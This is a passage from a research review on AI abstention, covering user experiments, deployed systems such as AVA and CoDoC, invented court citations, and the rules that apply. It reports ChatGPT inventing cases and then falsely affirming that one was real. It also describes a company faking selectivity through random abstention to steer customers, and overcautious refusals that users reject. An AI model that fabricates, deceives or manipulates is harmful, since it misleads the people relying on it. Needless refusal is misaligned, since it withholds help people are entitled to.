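Of the 455 people in the analysis, the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest counted as experts. In the table, a "good final answer" is either of the two good options, and "mental burden" is how demanding people found dealing with the AI's advice.

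| Group | Accepted advice, decisions 7–8 | Good final answers, decisions 3–6 | Good final answers, decisions 7–8 | Mental burden (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, AI sometimes abstained | 53.3% | 82% | 87% | 2.14 |
| Self-rated experts, AI always advised | 38.2% | 85% | 78% | 2.64 |
| Others, AI sometimes abstained | 68.1% | 84% | 85% | 2.81 |
| Others, AI always advised | 73.4% | 93% | 90% | 2.81 |

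Self-rated experts accepted more advice from the AI that had sometimes abstained, while other participants tended to accept less. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the drop among the other participants was not significant in the main model. On decisions 3 to 6, the self-rated experts' first choices were good about 73% of the time, the same as everyone else's. When Wolczynski and colleagues grouped participants by actual accuracy instead, they found no such pattern.

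Abstaining seems to have kept the experts interested in advice. Among experts whose first choice was poor, about 61% of those with the abstaining AI and 57% of the rest accepted advice before the two groups were treated differently. Afterwards, the figures were 67% and 41%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of reconciling their own views with constant advice. The experts reported a lower burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

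Part of the remaining difference between the groups may come from how often the AI disagreed with participants. Where the AI abstained in one group, it recommended a different good option in the other, even if the participant had already chosen a good one. Over the first six decisions, it disagreed with participants about three times on average in the group without abstentions, compared with once in the group with them. A confident investor told to switch from one sound fund to another might reasonably start to ignore the adviser.

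Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether disagreement made experts less willing to accept later advice. Among the 55 experts who always got advice, those the AI had disagreed with more often did not accept less advice later. But the AI disagreed with everyone in that group at least twice, so the comparison can't show how experts would have behaved without any disagreement. A third group, in which the AI confirmed experts' good choices, would help separate the benefit of abstaining from the harm of pointless advice.

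A random draw decided when the AI abstained, although the instructions had described it as advising only when its recommendations "would be highly valuable to you", and its advice as "high-confidence, high-value input". The advice it gave was no better than the advice the other group got, so the experts' extra acceptance was not a response to greater reliability and was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

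The effect did no harm in this experiment because all the advice was good. But a company might exploit it by withholding advice at random and calling this selectivity, so that confident customers accept more of its recommendations. It is unknown whether these customers would also accept more bad advice, since the experiment included none.

Abstentions also did not raise the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, which averaged 76 out of 100 on the last two decisions after abstentions and 78 without them. A survey of confidence would therefore have missed the change in what people did. Nahar and colleagues likewise found that random abstentions did not make a system's other answers more believable. The confidence result also counts against the usual account of the trust reason, in which users accept more answers because they infer that the remaining ones are better founded.

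The experts' final answers on the last two decisions were better with the abstaining AI, but Wolczynski and colleagues call this result exploratory. Part of the 9-point gap was there before the AI gave its advice, since experts with the abstaining AI made good first choices 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the other experts. The abstentions also worsened answers over decisions 3 to 6, where people with the abstaining AI ended with a good answer 83% of the time, compared with 91% for those who always got advice.

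Over the last six decisions, the experts had almost no net change in good answers, while the other participants lost about half a good answer each on average. A system that withheld only bad advice should do better.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that an AI abstain for confident users and always advise less confident ones. Their argument for constant advice is based on an AI that was never wrong. Under this policy, an AI that makes mistakes would give every doubtful recommendation to the people most likely to accept it.

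### People's own "I don't know"

A system that always answers may also discourage its users from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI.

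In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%. In the other experiments, where no money was at stake, people declined between 17% and 36% of questions on their own and between 1% and 6% with AI. The results were similar whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically, as with the summaries at the top of many search results.

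The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong nearly every time by choosing details that rarely appear in writing and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. Four of the experiments used 18 saved answers. One of these, that the turtle in the cartoon *Momo* is green, is correct according to the researchers' answer key.

Across the three experiments that reported accuracy, people who had nothing at stake were right on 27.5% of questions without AI and 9.2% with it. Wrong answers roughly doubled, from about 45 to about 89 per hundred questions. Some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, even though accuracy fell.

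Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In one experiment, they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and every question included a reminder of this. The share of questions they declined rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. At those rates, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it.

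The drop from 44% to 3% does not show that people rely too much on AI in general. Participants had no record of the AI's mistakes, and the chatbots they knew may well have been more accurate. The researchers tried three leading models, and all three failed the question about what vehicle one character drives but often answered the other questions correctly. People should say "I don't know" less often when they have advice that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large with such advice.

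However, the design of these experiments closely matches the questions on which abstention matters most. A system that could identify the questions it almost always gets wrong would decline them, and the experiments show how much harm answering them can do. None of the experiments included an AI that declined to answer. If abstention did not affect people's judgement, they would do about as well as people who had no AI, but the study of clinicians gives reason to doubt this assumption.

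### Measuring appropriate reliance

An experiment can measure appropriate reliance only if it includes both right and wrong answers. The financial advice in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment was always right, so they could detect people ignoring good advice but not people following bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues had the opposite problem. Papenmeier and colleagues showed right and wrong labels on the hard phrases to different people, so they couldn't see whether anyone could tell the two apart. According to Yazan and colleagues, the study of hedged medical answers didn't measure whether people rejected correct answers.

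The value of caution depends on how often a system is wrong. Suppose a hedge makes people reject an extra 20% of a system's right answers and an extra 20% of its wrong ones. If half of its answers are wrong, people reject 10 more wrong answers and 10 more right ones out of every 100. If only a tenth are wrong, they reject 2 more wrong answers and 18 more right ones. An experiment with many wrong answers can therefore make indiscriminate doubt look much more useful than it would be with a fairly reliable chatbot.

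Yazan and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, which varied from person to person, and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. People could also look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

People still relied on the chatbot too much or too little. Some checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. Whether people checked depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. A warm conversational style also made people agree more often with wrong answers. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not.

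These habits limit how much a warning can help if it relies on users to check the answer. A warning like "I'm not sure" adds little for users who check everything and may be ignored by those who never check. Withholding a doubtful answer at least keeps them from accepting a wrong one. But Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always answered, so their experiment can't show whether users who never check would then look for the answer elsewhere or make one up.

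## Deployed systems and the rules that apply to them

Users of a real product can leave as soon as it declines a question, while people in an experiment usually stay until the end. Records from deployed systems show how people respond when they are free to leave, but it is rarely possible to separate the effect of abstaining from the effects of everything else about the product.

### A research assistant that says "I don't know"

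AVA is a research assistant for people who work on public policy and international development. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) describe how it works and how people used it. They built AVA themselves, and several of them work for the World Bank or the software company Nouswise.

AVA answers only from a library of World Bank reports. It breaks a question into parts, searches for relevant passages, and drafts an answer that cites a page for each claim. A separate model then scores the draft on the share of claims the passages directly support and on how well independent sources agree. If either score is too low, or the evidence is too thin, AVA declines to answer, gives a short reason, and suggests rewording the question or trying a related topic with better evidence.

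Between 12 May and 31 August 2025, 2,679 people signed up for AVA. Its library held only about 50 reports at first, and it abstained on 40% to 70% of queries. On 9 July the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, and the abstention rate fell below 10% and stayed there. The builders had not changed the standard of evidence, so most of the early abstentions must have come from gaps in the library. A deployer can therefore answer more queries by expanding the library, without lowering its standard of evidence. But the abstention rate doesn't measure whether the answers stayed as reliable, and a larger library also contains more passages that look relevant but aren't.

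Most of the 20 users whom Karnatak and colleagues interviewed welcomed the abstentions, and several took them as a sign of honesty. One contrasted AVA with general chatbots that answer even when they aren't sure. Another said that "'I don't know' is half of the answer to what I am looking for", because it pointed him to gaps in the research. That inference was risky, especially in the early weeks, because AVA abstained when its own library lacked the evidence, and the answer might have been in one of the thousands of reports that the builders had yet to add.

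A third user said of AVA that "It does not fabricate". AVA's builders claim less, warning that specialised systems will still sometimes present wrong evidence and that people who trust a system highly may stop checking it. Most interviewees checked AVA's citations only when a claim was surprising or contained a number. Unlike Nahar and colleagues' participants, this user seems to have trusted AVA's other answers more because it sometimes abstained, and trusted them too much.

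Others disliked being told "I don't know". One found it "so rude", and one warned, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Repeated abstentions led some users to switch tools, according to Karnatak and colleagues. Switching is sensible if the World Bank's reports don't contain the answer, but the abstention protects a user who switches only if her next source is reliable or she checks it. Another user kept rephrasing his question until AVA answered. Rephrasing helps when the first wording was unclear, but after enough attempts AVA may also give a weak answer.

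The interviews show that some people do think the way the trust reason predicts, but not how many, because the interviewees were survey respondents who volunteered. About 73% of AVA's users used it in only one session, and those who gave up after a few abstentions were unlikely to volunteer for an hour-long video call. The survey results have the same weakness. In the final survey, 82% of 118 users agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy, but only 243 of the 2,212 people offered access completed that survey.

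These users also had other reasons to trust AVA. Of the 20 interviewed, 17 gave its page citations the highest score for usefulness, and several had trusted World Bank reports for years. To isolate the effect of abstaining, the builders would have needed to compare AVA with a version that had the same library and citations but always answered.

They did run a different randomised comparison, in which they made 552 people wait for access. Those offered AVA at once reported saving no more time with AI than those who waited. Reported time savings fell over the study both for one-time users and for people who came back for more than one session, but the returning users' savings fell by 1.8 to 3.3 hours a week less. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the difference was not significant at the 5% level and people who find a tool useful are more likely to return to it.

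### Votes, departures and surveys

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied a much larger sample of 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same request. Pasch used a trained classifier to separate safety refusals from replies in which the model declined because it lacked information or ability, and from replies that mentioned such a limitation but still attempted an answer.

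| Kind of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Attempted answer that mentions a limitation | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Declined for lack of information or ability | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Safety refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The third row is the closest to abstention, but the match is rough because it covers both missing information and inability to do a task. It includes replies from a model that couldn't give the current price of gold because it had no live data, and from models that couldn't do things such as open a web page. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and content of the replies, declining for lack of information or ability lowered a reply's chance of winning the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with 37 for a safety refusal. Mentioning a limitation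 and then trying to answer lowered it by about 10 points.

Replies of the third kind won somewhat more often when their content was closer to the user's request, but their length had no clear effect. A model that declines probably gains a little by showing that it understood the question.

These voters chose directly between an answer and a reply that declined to give one, unlike the participants who rated one reply at a time. Their votes therefore support the worry that training on people's preferences discourages abstention. The votes don't show how often people preferred a false answer, because Pasch did not check which answers were true. A voter who didn't know the price of gold could easily have picked an invented figure over an honest admission of not knowing. Visitors to the site are also often trying out chatbots, and a wrong answer may do them no harm.

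Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large collections of chat logs to study whether people leave after a model declines a request. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. He could measure the difference precisely for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, the rate was 3 to 17 percentage points lower after a refusal, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

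Kireyev studied only requests that a moderation tool had marked as at least slightly risky, so the refusals were mostly for safety. The same method could be applied to abstentions, but the results would be hard to interpret. A user who stops after reading "please ask a pharmacist" may have given up on the chatbot or may be calling a pharmacist, and a user who continues may only be repeating the request, as he found in one group.

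Surveys measure trust more directly but give little evidence of whether it is warranted. The Pew Research Center, an independent polling organisation, reports in *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025) that among Americans who had seen AI summaries above search results, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% had a lot. These figures don't show whether the public trusts the summaries too much or too little by O'Neill's standard, because they don't record which summaries people believed and which of those were right.

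### Scans that a system leaves to doctors

In medicine, a system that abstains can pass the case to someone qualified to decide it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described such a system, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC works alongside an existing AI that reads scans. It learns from past cases for which the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are known. It uses these to find the scores at which the AI is right more often than the clinician, then accepts the AI's reading at those scores and sends other cases to a clinician.

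The veterinary chatbot calculation produced the same rule. On past data from British breast screening, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure, in which two readers examine each scan, without missing more cancers. It would also have cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

These figures come from a reconstruction based on clinicians' opinions in the original records, not from clinicians treating patients with CoDoC's help. The reconstruction therefore assumes that clinicians would read a scan the same way after a machine had passed it to them. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because telling clinicians that a system had abstained changed their decisions.

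A related approach has since been used on real patients in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 463,094 women. The software marked scans as normal when it was very confident that they were, and raised an alert if a radiologist dismissed a scan it had rated highly suspicious. It gave no assessment of the scans in between. Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for further tests.

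This is encouraging evidence that software can be useful even if it gives no assessment of many cases. But radiologists still read every scan, and the comparison was not randomised because they could choose whether to use the software. The comparison also had no group in which the software assessed every scan, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from abstaining on the doubtful ones.

Users can come to disregard software that always gives an opinion. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One department used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, another to help diagnose lung cancer, and the third to help estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgment without giving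 a reason, which left the radiologists less certain. Only those in the lung department regularly took the AI's results into account, after working out how its findings related to their own. The others looked at the results but did not let them affect their decisions.

A radiologist who ignores a tool altogether avoids its errors but also loses its correct findings, so this isn't appropriate reliance. If the tools had abstained on doubtful cases, more of these radiologists might have stayed engaged. Abstention seemed to have that effect on the self-rated financial experts, possibly by reducing their mental burden. However, the lung radiologists stayed engaged with a tool that gave no reasons, because they made the effort to question it. The observations come from one hospital, and the tools and the work differed between departments, so it's unclear whether fewer opinions or better explained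 ones would have helped the other radiologists more.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best-documented cases of harm from confident errors. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists ten invented cases in that dispute. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

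*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the database contained more than 2,000 decisions from around the world by November 2026. Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025.

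Some of these errors had serious consequences. Charlotin lists two cases from April 2026. An appeals court in Iowa treated a self-represented person's arguments as abandoned because she had given no valid authority for them. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on authorities that didn't exist, so the parties suffered for an error neither had made.

The cases support the claim that people act on AI answers without checking them, even when they could. But they can't show that abstention would have prevented the harm. The database records errors that courts noticed, and leaves out filings in which the AI's citations were correct and cases in which a tool declined to supply a citation and the user went no further. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it, let alone compare tools that abstain with tools that don't.

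In most of the entries for spring 2026, the court inferred that someone had used AI, and the database names no tool. Even when it names one, nobody can tell whether the model was uncertain when it produced the false citation. If the model was confident, no confidence threshold would have made it abstain. Some of the named tools are specialised legal products, such as LexisNexis and CoCounsel, which search real documents but can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found legal research tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

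Many of the errors are subtler than an invented case. LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analyzed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. A model could have high confidence that a case exists and still misstate what the judge decided.

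If a chatbot had abstained, a litigant with a deadline and no lawyer could also have asked another chatbot the same question. One of the lawyers in *Mata* even asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the reply that it was.

Invented cases can be caught more easily by looking up the citations. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that checks whether a citation matches a known case, and a version for developers that checks all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million on record. This works however confident the model was. It can't detect when a real case fails to support the argument, which still takes a careful reader. Abstention may help more with such errors, provided the model can recognise its doubt.

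Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of new cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The count alone doesn't show whether it fell because models became more accurate or more willing to abstain, because users learned to check, or because judges stopped writing decisions about every false citation.

### Laws and public standards

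Courts have mostly responded by making the person who files responsible for checking citations. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule requires nothing of the AI system. It also gives the least help to the people who most need protection, because someone without a lawyer may not know how to check a citation.

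The European Union's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, but its Articles 13 to 15 apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Those articles were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

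Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. This includes the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people, which an overall error rate can hide. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness against errors and faults.

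None of the three articles requires a system to abstain. A provider might comply by having its system abstain, for example by sending doubtful loan applications to a person, and for some systems this may be the only practical way to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify that level or how to measure it. A provider that declared its system's selective risk without its coverage would mislead deployers, so regulators should ask for both.

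The Act's reasons concern both reliability and user trust. Its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, which requires reliable output, and Article 14 also addresses people's tendency to over-rely on machines. But the Act relies mainly on trained overseers to correct that tendency. The man with epilepsy has no overseer, and a general-purpose chatbot would not usually count as high-risk just because he asked it about his medicine. An app that a company sells for advising patients on their doses could well count as high-risk, as a medical device.

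In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness and as the base for the other qualities it lists, such as safety and fairness. On this view, a system that is often wrong doesn't deserve trust, however open or fair it is. The framework recommends that organisations document the limits of a system's knowledge and show that it can fail safely, particularly when someone uses it beyond those limits. Abstaining is an obvious way to fail safely, but the framework doesn't prescribe it.

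An earlier NIST publication, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), comes closest to a general requirement to abstain. Under its principle of "knowledge limits", a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. Phillips and colleagues reason that this can increase trust by preventing misleading, dangerous or unjust outputs. They infer greater trust directly from greater reliability, and the experiments with users don't support that inference. The principle is voluntary, and each organisation has to decide what confidence is sufficient.

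### Developers' rules for their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with uncertainty more directly than these laws and standards do. In its 2025 versions, it advised a model to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially where a mistake could cause serious harm. That reason concerns the user's reliance more than the model's error rate. The Spec also ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

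1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

The ranking places abstention above any wrong answer, but it doesn't determine how often a model should abstain, because the model must choose before anyone knows whether its answer is right. Suppose a developer gives a confident right answer 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. If p is the model's chance of being right, a hedged answer scores 0.8p − (1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining when p is above about 56%. A confident answer scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than hedging when p is above about 91%. With these values, the model should abstain below 56%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer confidently above 91%.

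If the developer instead considers a hedged error nearly harmless, at −0.2, the model should abstain only below 20% confidence. Both sets of values fit the ranking. The choice between them depends on how people treat hedged answers, which varied widely with the wording in the experiments. If people accept most hedged answers, as they did in Sun and colleagues' study, a hedged error does almost as much harm as a confident one.

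If its customers' ratings resemble those that Nahar and colleagues collected, a developer that followed this ranking would sometimes have to train its models to give responses that customers rate lower.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, requires Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution doesn't set a threshold for abstaining, and it says that unhelpful answers have real downsides, which is a reason not to abstain too often.

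Its reasons cover both reliability and user trust. A passage on people's independence of thought says that we often depend on sources we can't check, such as a doctor or an encyclopedia, but that this is appropriate only if the source is reliable and our trust responds to that reliability. This is very close to Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust. A model can't meet the second requirement alone, because that requirement also depends on what users notice and what the deployer shows them.

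Under the constitution, Claude should also by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This applies whatever the company deploying Claude instructs. It helps users proceed, but without a truthful reason for declining, they can't tell an abstention from a business decision.

Both documents state what a company wants from its models, but the benchmark results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that the models don't always comply. If OpenAI and Anthropic published each new model's coverage and selective risk on questions like those their users ask, outsiders could check how closely the models follow these rules.
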